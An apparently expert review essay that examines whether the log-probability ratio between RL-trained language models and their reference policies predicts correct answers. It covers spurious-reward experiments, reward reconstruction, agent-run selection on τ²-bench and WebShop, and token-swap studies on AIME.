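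Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, was trained with GRPO and five rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | What earned a mark of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True label | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
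| Wrong label | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any non-empty boxed expression | 13.8 |

Other families behaved differently. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model that started at 41.6 per cent, improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0 per cent, stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and gained a lot only from true labels. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8 per cent and gained little or got worse when the reward was spurious.

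Much of the change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a change of habit. Before training, 65 per cent of its solutions contained Python code, which the model wrote out without being able to run it. Under random rewards this share rose as high as 95.6 per cent. Solutions with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time and those without it 28.0 per cent. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 for the second figure, but only 28.0 fits the overall accuracy of 49.4.)

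A rough calculation shows how this would affect the log-ratio. The total probability of solutions with Python rose about 1.5-fold, and that of the rest fell to about an eighth of its former value, so their log-ratios are roughly +0.39 and −2.07. Of the untrained model's answers, 80 per cent of the right ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones contain code. A score based only on whether an answer contains Python would therefore have a pooled AUROC of 0.65 on them, though some of this may come from the model using code on easier problems. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the log-ratio had recovered a verifier, even though the training reward was random.

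On Qwen2.5-7B, a score with the same preference for Python would have an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. That model used code in 92.2 per cent of its solutions. It was right 39.9 per cent of the time when it used code and 61.5 per cent when it did not.

In theory, a log-ratio from the random-reward run can't measure correctness. Every answer has the same expected reward, so the optimal policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy itself, and every log-ratio should be zero. Any nonzero log-ratio in the trained model comes from something other than the expected reward. With the format reward, a log-ratio that matched the reward would be higher for answers with a box. In the wrong-label run, it would rank the wrong majority answer above the right one on the training problems, yet the model improved on MATH-500. If the log-ratio did predict correct answers on MATH-500, it would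 do so despite a training reward that favored wrong ones.

Researchers disagree about where the gains come from. Shao and colleagues attribute them to clipping, which has little effect on tokens that are already likely and so tends to strengthen existing behavior. When they switched clipping off, the steady rise in code use and accuracy did not appear within 650 steps, and individual runs drifted up or down by chance. The 2026 revision of their paper adds a warning that such gains need not reflect real improvement in ability.

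Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gains on MATH-500 and attribute them to leaked test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8 per cent, and Qwen did so in none on a newer benchmark. They also found that the apparent improvement mostly raised the model to the score it could already reach without the chat template. On freshly generated arithmetic, which no model could have memorised, rewarding correct answers improved performance steadily, random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also traces the gains to memorisation, and identifies layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall.

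Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to weak baselines in this literature. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no extra training. However, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that random rewards also improve Llama and QwQ models. Problems leaked into Qwen's training data can't explain those gains. They also argue that clipping bias is too weak for a model to learn anything from it alone, and that it mainly makes the model more deterministic.

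For the log-ratio it doesn't much matter whether the gain comes from memory, formatting or a preference for code, since none of these is the verifier. More determinism matters a good deal. In the simplest case, training raises each answer's base probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = (\alpha - 1)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

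The log-ratio then ranks the answers to a problem in the same order as the base model's probability. It would predict correctness wherever the base model's most probable answers tend to be right, and the reasoning model would add no information. The rank bias in the Lean experiment is consistent with this, since the correct proofs that became more probable were the ones that were already most likely.

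The base model's most probable answers aren't always right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-reward experiment with different training sets. With 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as before. With 10,000 varied user prompts, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. An instruction-tuned OLMo 3 checkpoint trained on 100 mathematics problems became slightly more certain of its answers, but its accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) fell from 86 to about 32 per cent.

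In that OLMo run, the share of answers that were right fell to a bit over a third of its former value, while the share that were wrong rose to almost five times its former value. The log-ratio between the trained model and its base would therefore favour wrong answers on average. So training on a random reward can make the log-ratio look like a verifier in one model and favour wrong answers in another. A study that reports a good AUROC after real RLVR would be much more convincing if it also reported the AUROC for the log-ratio after training the same base model on random rewards, and for the base model's probability alone.

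### Reconstructing a reward from samples

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also work backwards from two models to a reward, but they don't read the log-ratio. They train a new network to estimate it from text. For each prompt they take one response from the trained model and several from the model before training, four by default. The network *R* gives each response a score, and its training objective is to pick out the trained model's response:

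$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The scores that do this best equal the sequence log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the method would therefore rank the answers to a prompt in the same order as calculating the log-ratio directly. It doesn't require token probabilities, so it could work on a model that outsiders can only query.

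To test it, Beigi and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and used five known reward models, which were networks trained on human preferences or similar judgements rather than verifiers. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and known rewards ran from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way in 84 to 88 per cent of cases. The paper's introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 throughout, but its table shows lower values. When Beigi and colleagues trained a fresh policy on the reconstructed reward, GPT-4 as judge preferred its answers to the original policy's in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, close to the 50 per cent expected if the models were identical.

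This is good evidence that training on a graded reward changes a model's behaviour enough for someone to recover most of the reward's ranking from it. It is weaker evidence about the raw log-ratio, which includes every quirk of both models at every token. A separate network with about 100 million parameters, trained on 50,000 pairs of responses, can learn only patterns that recur across many pairs, which probably filters out much of the noise. With 5,000 pairs the correlation was 0.79, so the agreement also depends on the amount of training text.

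The result may not carry over to verifiers either. Preference models often respond to qualities such as tone, caution and length, which a small network can detect, but a verifier's reward for a competition problem depends on whether the answer is correct. To recover that reward for new problems, the small network would have to check the mathematics or rely on features of the writing that tend to accompany correct answers.

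## Picking and predicting successful agent runs with released model pairs

Oh and colleagues also ran the largest direct test of the log-ratio on released pairs of models. They used the log-ratio to choose among several runs of a software agent and to predict whether a single run had succeeded. They also tried to find the step where a failed run went wrong.

### Models, tasks and scores

The main experiments used Gemma4-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-14B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The reference policy was the base model for the Gemma and Qwen pairs. For Olmo, it was an intermediate checkpoint from after preference training, so that pair should differ only by the final reinforcement learning stage.

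The tasks came from four benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop and must follow the company's written rules, while a second model, Kimi-K2.5, plays the customer. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product in a simulated online store. BFCLv4-MT tests sequences of function calls over several turns, and AgentDojo covers general tasks that require tools.

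Each message or tool call the agent writes is one step in a run, and the customer or tool replies before the next step. In the selection experiment, Oh and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model writes long reasoning before it acts, so they used the log-ratio to score mostly short messages and commands.

Oh and colleagues turned the token log-ratios into one score per run in two stages, first combining the tokens within each step and then combining the steps. If a step's tokens have log-ratios of 0.1, 2.0 and −0.3, their mean is 0.6, their maximum 2.0 and their minimum −0.3. Steps can be combined by the same rules, or by using only the last step. They tried 25 combinations of rules for the two stages.

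The best combination depended on the task. For choosing between runs, averaging over the tokens in each step and then taking the lowest step average often worked well. For predicting success on airline tasks, the best choice was to take the maximum token score in each step and average over the steps. On retail tasks, it was to take the minimum token score in the last step, so a single token determined the score of a whole conversation.

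Oh and colleagues suggest that retail runs often end with one decisive action, such as an exchange, whereas airline conversations involve negotiation over many steps. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it after seeing which rules performed best. If token log-ratios are advantages, it is natural to add them up, and a rule that keeps only one extreme token discards nearly all of that sum.

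### The competing scores

WildReward-8B and ThinkPRM (in 7 and 14 billion parameter versions) are ready-made reward models. WildReward was trained on conversations between users and chatbots, and it scores each run from 1 to 5. ThinkPRM was trained to check mathematical solutions step by step, and its score for a run is the average probability that a step is correct. Neither was trained on tasks like these, so beating them is not very impressive.

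The confidence scores matter more here because they use only the finished model. One of them, Self-Certainty, measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the run. Oh and colleagues compute it as the negative of the average log-probability of the 20 most probable tokens. This is high when one token dominates, because the other 19 are then very unlikely.

DeepConf averages a similar quantity within each step. Its "Tail" version uses only the last step, and its "B10" version averages the least confident tenth of the steps. The original method used overlapping windows of tokens. Oh and colleagues used steps instead because the record of an agent's run also contains text the agent did not write.

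### Choosing one run out of eight

Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task eight times. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, was 0.7 on WebShop and the airline tasks and 0.4 on the other two benchmarks. The table gives success rates as percentages. A greedy run is a single run at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token.

| Benchmark and model | Greedy run | Random choice of eight | Highest log-ratio | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
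|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4-MT, Gemma | 19.0 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 33% |
| BFCLv4-MT, Qwen | 42.5 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 | 42% |
| WebShop, Gemma | 32.0 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 30% |
| WebShop, Qwen | 21.0 | 26.4 | 42.0 | 49.0 | 69% |
| AgentDojo, Gemma | 48.5 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 | 46% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen | 94.8 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 48% |
| Airline, Gemma | 34.0 | 34.5 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 57% |
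| Airline, Qwen | 60.0 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 55% |
| Average, Gemma | 33.4 | 33.1 | 38.8 | 45.4 | 46% |
| Average, Qwen | 54.6 | 54.7 | 62.1 | 67.5 | 58% |

On average, choosing runs by the log-ratio achieved about half the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. Much of this came from one benchmark per model. Without WebShop, Qwen's share of the possible improvement falls from 58 to 49 per cent, and without the airline tasks, Gemma's falls from 46 to 37 per cent.

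Oh and colleagues report a relative lead of 15.5 per cent for Gemma and 11.3 per cent for Qwen over the best competing score, or 5.2 and 6.3 percentage points. The competing scores averaged between 27.4 and 33.6 per cent for Gemma and between 51.5 and 55.8 per cent for Qwen. Most did no better than picking a run at random, and for Gemma all three confidence scores did worse.

A greedy run is a tougher comparison because it takes an eighth of the compute needed to generate the eight sampled runs. The log-ratio only matched the greedy run on BFCLv4-MT and did worse on AgentDojo. For both models, the greedy run on AgentDojo solved exactly as many tasks as perfect selection from the eight sampled runs, so no selection method could have beaten it. The log-ratio beat the greedy run on WebShop and the airline tasks, where sampling often solved tasks that the greedy run did not.

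Some of these gains could be luck. Picking the Gemma run with the highest log-ratio for each task succeeded on 24 of the 50 airline tasks, compared with an average of 17.25 for picking at random. Only 29 of the tasks had a successful run among the eight, so the standard deviation of random picking is at most about 2.6 tasks. This puts the log-ratio's result at least 2.6 standard deviations above chance. The same calculation gives at least 4.5 for Qwen on WebShop, which has 100 test tasks, but only 1.5 for Qwen on the airline tasks and 1.1 for Gemma on WebShop.

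These figures are not adjusted for picking the best-scoring rule. Among 25 independent rules with no predictive value, the best would on average score about two standard deviations above chance. The real rules overlap, so selection must inflate the results by less than that, but only Qwen's WebShop result is clearly too large to be explained by selection.

In an appendix, Oh and colleagues repeat the comparison with one fixed rule for every benchmark, though the rule given in the text differs from the one in the table's caption. They rank eight ways of choosing a run, including random choice. The log-ratio's average rank worsened from 1.50 with tuned rules to 2.44 with the fixed one. That is still the best of the eight, so its advantage does not depend entirely on tuning.

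### Extra training on the task itself

A smaller WebShop experiment comes closer to the conditions that the theory assumes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted each of the 100 tasks eight times. Choosing one run per task at random would give a successful run for 31 tasks on average, and perfect choice would give one for 45. Choosing by the log-ratio between this model and its base gave a successful run for 35 tasks, the same number as choosing by ThinkPRM-14B. The number was 33 for AgentPRM, a reward model that Oh and colleagues trained specifically for WebShop. They write that AgentPRM "largely underperforms" the log-ratio, but the difference is two tasks.

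They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on WebShop with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.01. For this pair, the reference policy was the exact starting checkpoint, and the training rewarded success at the same kind of task. Selecting runs by the new log-ratio gave a successful run for 38 tasks. This achieved half of the possible gain, compared with 29 per cent for the released pair.

All the runs came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reference policy here, so the score could not do well just by detecting which model wrote a run. This is a cleaner test than the others, but the improvement over the released pair is only three tasks. Training also applied a small penalty for invalid actions, so part of the score may reflect whether the commands were well formed.

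### Predicting whether a run succeeded

Each model attempted each of the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks once, using greedy decoding. Oh and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model from Anthropic, to read every run and judge whether it had succeeded. The table gives AUROCs. The columns for confidence scores and reward models show only the best result of each type in each row, which gives these methods an advantage.

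| Tasks and model | Share of runs that succeeded | Log-ratio | Best confidence score | Best reward model | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma4-4B | 34.0% | 0.865 | 0.840 | 0.478 | 0.615 |
| Airline, Qwen3.5-9B | 60.0% | 0.720 | 0.642 | 0.655 | 0.726 |
| Airline, Qwen3-14B | 12.0% | 0.739 | 0.682 | 0.314 | 0.519 |
| Airline, Olmo-3-7B | 30.8% | 0.799 | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.715 |
| Retail, Gemma4-4B | 45.6% | 0.690 | 0.416 | 0.643 | 0.852 |
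| Retail, Qwen3.5-9B | 64.9% | 0.678 | 0.496 | 0.610 | 0.899 |
| Retail, Qwen3-14B | 50.0% | 0.715 | 0.608 | 0.689 | 0.864 |
| Retail, Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 0.664 | 0.608 | 0.670 | 0.656 |

The log-ratio beat every confidence score in all eight settings. On the airline tasks it averaged 0.781, compared with 0.644 for Sonnet as a judge. On the retail tasks Sonnet scored much higher than the log-ratio for three of the four models, so a developer who can afford a strong judge would do better to use one there.

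The airline samples are too small for precise conclusions. Gemma's AUROC of 0.865 comes from 17 successes and 33 failures, which gives a standard error of about 0.06. Oh and colleagues resampled the runs to get 95 per cent intervals. Gemma's interval ran from 0.72 to 0.97. Qwen3-14B had only six successes, and its interval ran from 0.44 to 0.96, which includes 0.5, the AUROC expected by chance. They do not claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

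Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The table of intervals and the main table give slightly different AUROCs for the same test, most noticeably for Olmo (0.757 and 0.799). Olmo's success rate of 30.8 per cent can't come from 50 runs, because 15 successes would be 30 per cent and 16 would be 32. Either the sample was smaller or the figure is wrong.

The choice of rule matters even more here than for selecting runs. The eight AUROCs in the table average 0.734. In a separate analysis, Oh and colleagues took the best of the 25 rules in each setting, and those AUROCs averaged 0.732. This suggests that the main results are about as good as any rule could achieve on the test runs.

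Choosing the best of 25 rules would make even a useless score look informative. If the rules were independent, the best AUROC from a useless score would average about 0.67 for Gemma on the airline tasks and 0.61 on the retail tasks. Olmo's airline result has an uncertain sample size, but six of the other seven AUROCs exceed the corresponding figure, so the log-ratio probably contains some information about success, though it is harder to say how much.

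With one fixed rule, the log-ratio's average rank among the eight scoring methods worsened from 1.62 to 3.75. Ranks assigned at random would average 4.5. Sonnet had the best average rank, and ThinkPRM-14B, a model trained to check mathematics, was close behind the log-ratio at 4.12. On a new task with no labelled runs for choosing a rule, the log-ratio's performance should be closer to the fixed-rule result.

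The comparison allowed no similar choice for the confidence scores. On Olmo's retail runs, DeepConf B10 had an AUROC of 0.288, so less confident runs succeeded more often. Reversing its sign would give 0.712, better than the log-ratio's 0.664. Knowing to reverse the sign requires seeing the outcomes, but so does knowing to choose the minimum token in the last step.

### How much the ratio adds to one model's probabilities

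Oh and colleagues also scored the runs by the log-probabilities of each model alone, using the same 25 rules. This comparison is fairer because it uses the best rule for each score.

| Score | Best AUROC, average of eight settings |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.732 |
| Log-probability under the finished model | 0.679 |
| Log-probability under the reference policy | 0.695 |

The log-ratio's lead is only 0.053 over the finished model and 0.037 over the reference policy, though they describe it as large. For most of these pairs, the reference policy is a base model with no post-training, and its probabilities alone provide about five sixths of the log-ratio's margin over chance. Some of that margin comes from picking the best rule, which helps all three scores. The comparison still favours the log-ratio, which ranked first most often and had an average rank of 1.44 out of three, but its lead is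 too small to show that the signal comes mainly from what reinforcement learning changed.

A variant of the score raises a similar doubt. In theory, the advantage belongs to the token that the agent wrote. The variant, progress k-advantage, instead averages the log-probabilities of the *k* most probable tokens under each model and takes the difference. This measures how the two models differ at that position, and the written token has no direct effect on it. The variant still reached an average AUROC of 0.732 on the airline tasks and 0.646 on the retail tasks, compared with 0.781 and 0.671 for the ordinary log-ratio.

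The variant did much worse at choosing between runs. Its average success rates were 34.1 per cent for Gemma and 58.1 per cent for Qwen, so its gain over random choice was less than half the log-ratio's. Knowing which token the agent wrote therefore seems to help more when comparing runs at the same task than runs at different tasks.

One reason could be pooling across tasks, which lets a score predict success just by tracking how difficult each request is. Oh and colleagues plot the average score over the course of successful and failed runs. On the airline tasks, the two averages differ from the start, when the agent has usually had little chance to make a decisive mistake. On the retail tasks, they stay close until near the end, which fits better with a score that depends on what the agent does.

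In the selection experiment, all eight runs attempt the same task, so differences in difficulty alone can't explain the result. Selecting by log-ratio still recovered more than half of the possible gain on the airline tasks for both models. This is better evidence than the AUROCs, even though the AUROCs look higher.

Oh and colleagues illustrate the benefit of subtracting the base model's log-probabilities with one run, in which the agent correctly refuses to cancel a flight. The finished model gives the correct tool calls low probabilities, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary language. The base model gives them even lower probabilities, so their log-ratios are positive. Words relevant to the airline's rules, such as "business class", also mostly have positive log-ratios. But training a model to use tools should raise the probability of tool calls in general, whether or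 not they are correct, and a single successful run can't show whether a wrong call would have had a lower log-ratio.

### Runs by other models

The Gemma pair's log-ratio had an AUROC of 0.754 on Qwen3.5-9B's airline runs and 0.727 on Qwen3-14B's, while the best confidence scores reached 0.587 and 0.648. It did about as well as the Qwen models' own log-ratios, which had AUROCs of 0.720 and 0.739.

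This is useful because a small open pair could monitor a model whose probabilities are not public. It also rules out the explanation that the score works only by detecting a model's own writing. However, Gemma and Qwen come from different companies with different training data and rewards. If their ratios predict success equally well, both ratios probably reflect something general, such as a preference for orderly tool use, rather than the details of one developer's verifier. With only 50 tasks per model, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the pairs.

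### Finding the step that went wrong

Who and When is a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each run has a label for the decisive error, the earliest mistake that caused the failure. Oh and colleagues predicted that the step with the lowest score was the decisive error, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the labeled step exactly.

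The log-ratio was compared with AgenTracer, a model that other researchers had trained with GRPO on 2,500 failed runs with labelled errors. The log-ratio did nearly as well as AgenTracer on the hand-crafted part of the collection, and Oh and colleagues describe the results on both parts as promising. For Gemma, the variant based on the *k* most probable tokens sometimes did better than the ordinary log-ratio.

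It is a good result to come close to a specialised model without any labels, but the task is so hard that every method had low accuracy. The test also included only failed runs, so it doesn't show whether the lowest step in a successful run looks any different. Anyone building a monitor that raises an alarm at every low step would need that information.

### Blending the reference policy

Oh and colleagues also tried to build a better reference policy by mixing the weights of Qwen3.5-9B and its base in nine proportions, from 10 to 90 per cent of the finished model. Plain averaging, which had helped in Sokoban, mostly made results worse on the airline tasks. TIES, a merging method designed to limit interference between weight changes, improved the AUROC for most mixtures containing 20 to 70 per cent of the finished model.

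Plain averaging has little room to help. If log-probabilities changed in a straight line as the weights moved from the base model to the finished one, then for a mixture with a share α of the finished model

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{final}} - \log \pi_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,(\log \pi_{\mathrm{final}} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}})$$

Every score would shrink by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same. Any change in AUROC can only come from departures from this straight line, and these may not bring the mixture closer to the true starting checkpoint. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reference should be neither too close to the finished model nor too far from it. The TIES results fit this, but they come from one model and 50 runs, where the standard error of a single AUROC is about 0.07.

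Olmo is a more direct test because its reference policy already includes the earlier stages of post-training. If those stages mainly added noise to the other pairs' log-ratios, Olmo's should predict success better. It ranked second of four on the airline tasks and last on the retail tasks. These rankings don't settle the question because the models differ in too many other ways, and Oh and colleagues' selection experiment did not include Olmo. Olmo's results do show that a log-ratio can predict success without including the whole change from base model to chat assistant.

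### Beyond these benchmarks

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* compares a trained agent with its base model by applying the log-ratio to runs from both. When the researchers held the history fixed and compared single actions, the trained model's actions were not consistently better than the base model's. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the trained model's actions also remained plausible under the base model.

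That casts some doubt on the view that each step's log-ratio measures how good the step was. If training improves whole runs without reliably improving single actions, a step's log-ratio could be positive just because the trained agent tends to act differently at that point. The total over a run might still predict success, for example if the benefit comes from many small choices that work well together.

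Oh and colleagues' benchmarks contain no mathematics problems or programming contests, where RLVR is most common and a verifier can check every answer. Success at customer service also depends on following rules and on what the customer does, so the AUROCs for written solutions may be higher or lower than those above.

On mathematics, a single model's log-probability already predicts correctness to some extent, so the log-ratio should be compared with it. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) finds that the correlation between log-probability and correctness varies in strength and even direction across several datasets. It tends to be strongest on MATH-500, for both base and post-trained models. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, base models often show a large negative correlation and post-trained models a small positive one.

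On IFEval, the base model's more likely answers tend to be wrong, so subtracting its log-probability should help. On MATH-500, both models' log-probabilities tend to be higher for correct answers, so the subtraction could remove useful information. The log-ratio from a released pair could then rank mathematical solutions better than chance but worse than the finished model's log-probability alone, which requires only one checkpoint.

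## Which tokens the ratio marks, and whether they matter for accuracy

The most detailed study of the log-ratio on mathematics is *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, published at a conference as *Beyond Magnitude* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026). It examines single tokens instead of finished answers to find where training changed the model within a solution, and whether those changes explain the gain in accuracy.

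The study covers three models whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (ORZ) and DAPO-Qwen-32B both started from Qwen2.5-32B, and UniReason-14B started from Qwen3-14B-Base. The reference policy is therefore the true starting checkpoint, which it was not for most of Oh and colleagues' released pairs. Each model wrote 32 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Accuracy was 3.0 per cent before training and 46.2 per cent after it for ORZ, 6.7 and 52.5 for DAPO, and 11.5 and 54.6 for UniReason. (ORZ and DAPO share a base model, so the gap between their starting scores probably comes from their different prompt templates.)

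### Two tails

Many token log-ratios are near zero. The rest form two tails, with large positive values in text written by the trained model and large negative values in text written by the base model. Huang and colleagues also plotted histograms of the KL divergence between the two models and of entropy, which measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are. Those histograms look almost the same whichever model wrote the text.

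The difference arises because entropy and KL divergence describe a position, while the log-ratio also depends on the token written there. Suppose the base model gives "So" and "Let" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 as the next token, and the trained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence is 0.53 whichever token comes next, but the log-ratio is −1.25 for "So" and +0.98 for "Let". The base model usually writes "So", which produces the negative tail, and the trained model usually writes "Let", which produces the positive one.

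Any two models that differ would show such tails, even if training had rewarded answers at random, because the log-ratio indicates which model more likely wrote the text. Huang and colleagues sorted the text by which model wrote it, not by whether the answer was right, so the histograms can't show whether correct answers have higher log-ratios.

### Replacing the base model's tokens

To find out whether the marked tokens affect accuracy, Huang and colleagues let the base model write solutions and replaced some of its tokens along the way. Each position takes three steps:

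1. The base model samples a token.
2. The program computes the token's log-ratio and keeps the token unless the log-ratio is below a negative threshold.
3. If it is below the threshold, the trained model samples a token for that position instead.

The base model then continues from whichever token is now in place. With a threshold of −0.5, the rule rejects a token if the trained model gives it less than 61 per cent of the probability the base model gives it.

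Replacing about a tenth of the tokens or fewer raised the base model's accuracy to roughly that of the trained model. For UniReason, replacing 5.4 per cent of tokens raised accuracy to 53.7 per cent, and for DAPO, replacing 8.8 per cent raised it to 52.0 per cent. For ORZ, replacing 10.8 per cent matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, but this was the best result from five thresholds, and the others gave between 42.8 and 44.9 per cent.

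Other criteria needed more replacements. Of these, redrawing tokens where the KL divergence was high needed the fewest, followed by redrawing where the base model's entropy was high. Replacing tokens at random raised accuracy much more slowly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the log-ratio is the most precise way to find the tokens that matter for reasoning.

Some of that advantage comes from the rule itself, as the two-word example shows. Suppose both criteria select this position and, for simplicity, that even the least likely tokens can be sampled, although the experiments never sampled them.

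| Token | Base model | Trained model | After the KL rule | After the log-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Let | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Both rules find the same position, but the log-ratio rule makes fewer replacements there and has a larger effect. The KL rule redraws the token every time, even when the base model has already written "Let". The log-ratio rule redraws it only when the base model has written "So", which happens 70 per cent of the time. "So" then remains only if the trained model also draws it, which means the log-ratio rule produces "Let" more often than the trained model does.

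When about 8 per cent of DAPO's tokens are replaced, the most common replacements are ordinary tokens: "the", the dollar sign that marks a formula, a backslash, and a full stop followed by a blank line. Huang and colleagues point out that the list of replacements contains more mathematical symbols than the list for entropy, and they suggest that such tokens may contribute more to reasoning. The words with the highest log-ratios, which include "combine", "simplify" and "wait", look more closely related to reasoning.

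The experiment shows that the choice of marked tokens affects accuracy, since changing them changed the average. But it compares ways of generating text, and a test of correctness has to compare finished answers. The trained DAPO model chose the tokens in both its right and its wrong answers, and 47.5 per cent of its answers were wrong. On some problems accuracy stayed at zero however many tokens came from the trained model, so any high log-ratio there would be a false positive.

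Huang and colleagues do not report an AUROC within each problem, which would directly test whether the log-ratio predicts correct answers. Calculating it would have needed little more work, since they already had 32 graded answers per problem from each model, along with the token probabilities.

### Swapping tokens in both directions

The replacement experiment adapts one from *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, one model generated the text, and the other supplied the next token wherever the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them exceeded a threshold. This divergence is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence and ranges from 0 to 0.69. In the forward direction, the base model generated the text and the trained model supplied the replacements, and in the reverse direction they switched roles.

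The base model was again Qwen2.5-32B. One trained version used DAPO and the other used SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO. The table counts only swaps that changed the token and gives accuracies as percentages.

| Contest and recipe | Direction | Tokens swapped | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 3.9% | 8.2 | over 25 |
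| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 5.0% | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 7.8% | 8.2 | over 44 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 10.1% | 44.8 | under 8.5 |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 1.5% | 5.3 | over 14 |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 4.7% | 12.7 | under 4 |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 6.5% | 5.0 | over 33 |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 9.9% | 32.0 | under 4.5 |

For SimpleRL on AIME 2025, about 13 changed tokens per answer were enough. Meng and colleagues also capped the number of swaps and let the first model finish alone. Accuracy changed gradually as they raised the cap, so the gain does not depend on a single token.

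A strict enough version of this experiment has to succeed. With a threshold of zero, the trained model supplies every token at which the two models differ, so the mixed text has the same distribution as the trained model's own. The log-ratio rule reaches the same end point when its threshold is so high that it rejects every token. Meng and colleagues prove a more general limit for a rule based on KL divergence:

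$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{mix}} \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{RL}}) \le \varepsilon \, \mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

where ε is the threshold and *N*₀ the number of tokens that the rule leaves alone. With a threshold of 0.03 and 1,000 such tokens the limit is 30, which guarantees very little. The true gap is probably far smaller, because the models barely differ at most positions. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. Once the swaps cover most of the remaining positions, it is no surprise that accuracy recovers. The surprise is how few positions there are.

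This sparsity seems to be specific to reinforcement learning. When Meng and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 worked examples, its probabilities changed at many more positions. If a released reasoning model had both kinds of training after its base model, the changes from fine-tuning could therefore easily outnumber those from reinforcement learning.

In the reverse swaps, accuracy collapsed even though the base model's tokens mostly looked reasonable and a human reader would often consider them interchangeable with the ones they replaced. A strongly negative log-ratio can therefore mark a reasonable token, rather than a mistake, after which the model is less likely to finish correctly. If the answer is correct anyway, the token did no damage, but its log-ratio still lowers the answer's total.

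Training can change the probability of the same word a lot in one place and hardly at all in another. Meng and colleagues found that "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions where the base and trained models diverged strongly, but the two models hardly differed at most places where "the" occurred.

### Going further in the same direction

If the log-ratio points from worse reasoning to better, exaggerating it might improve on the trained model. Huang and colleagues define an extrapolated policy:

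$$\log \pi_{\gamma} = \log \pi_{\mathrm{RL}} + \gamma\,(\log \pi_{\mathrm{RL}} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}) + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1, and γ sets the strength. They used small values of γ, 0.05 and 0.1. With γ at 0.1, the probability of "Let" in the example rises from 0.80 to 0.83. They applied the formula only where a token's log-ratio fell below the threshold, because changing every position could disturb already good predictions.

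In the first version, the base model generated the text and the replacement tokens came from the extrapolated policy. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME 2024. Its last column averages all ten combinations of threshold and γ that Huang and colleagues tried.

| Model | Ordinary replacement | Trained model alone | Extrapolation, best setting | Extrapolation, average setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
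| ORZ | 43.3 | 46.2 | 47.5 | 45.8 |
| DAPO | 51.7 | 52.5 | 55.4 | 53.9 |
| UniReason | 54.1 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 54.3 |

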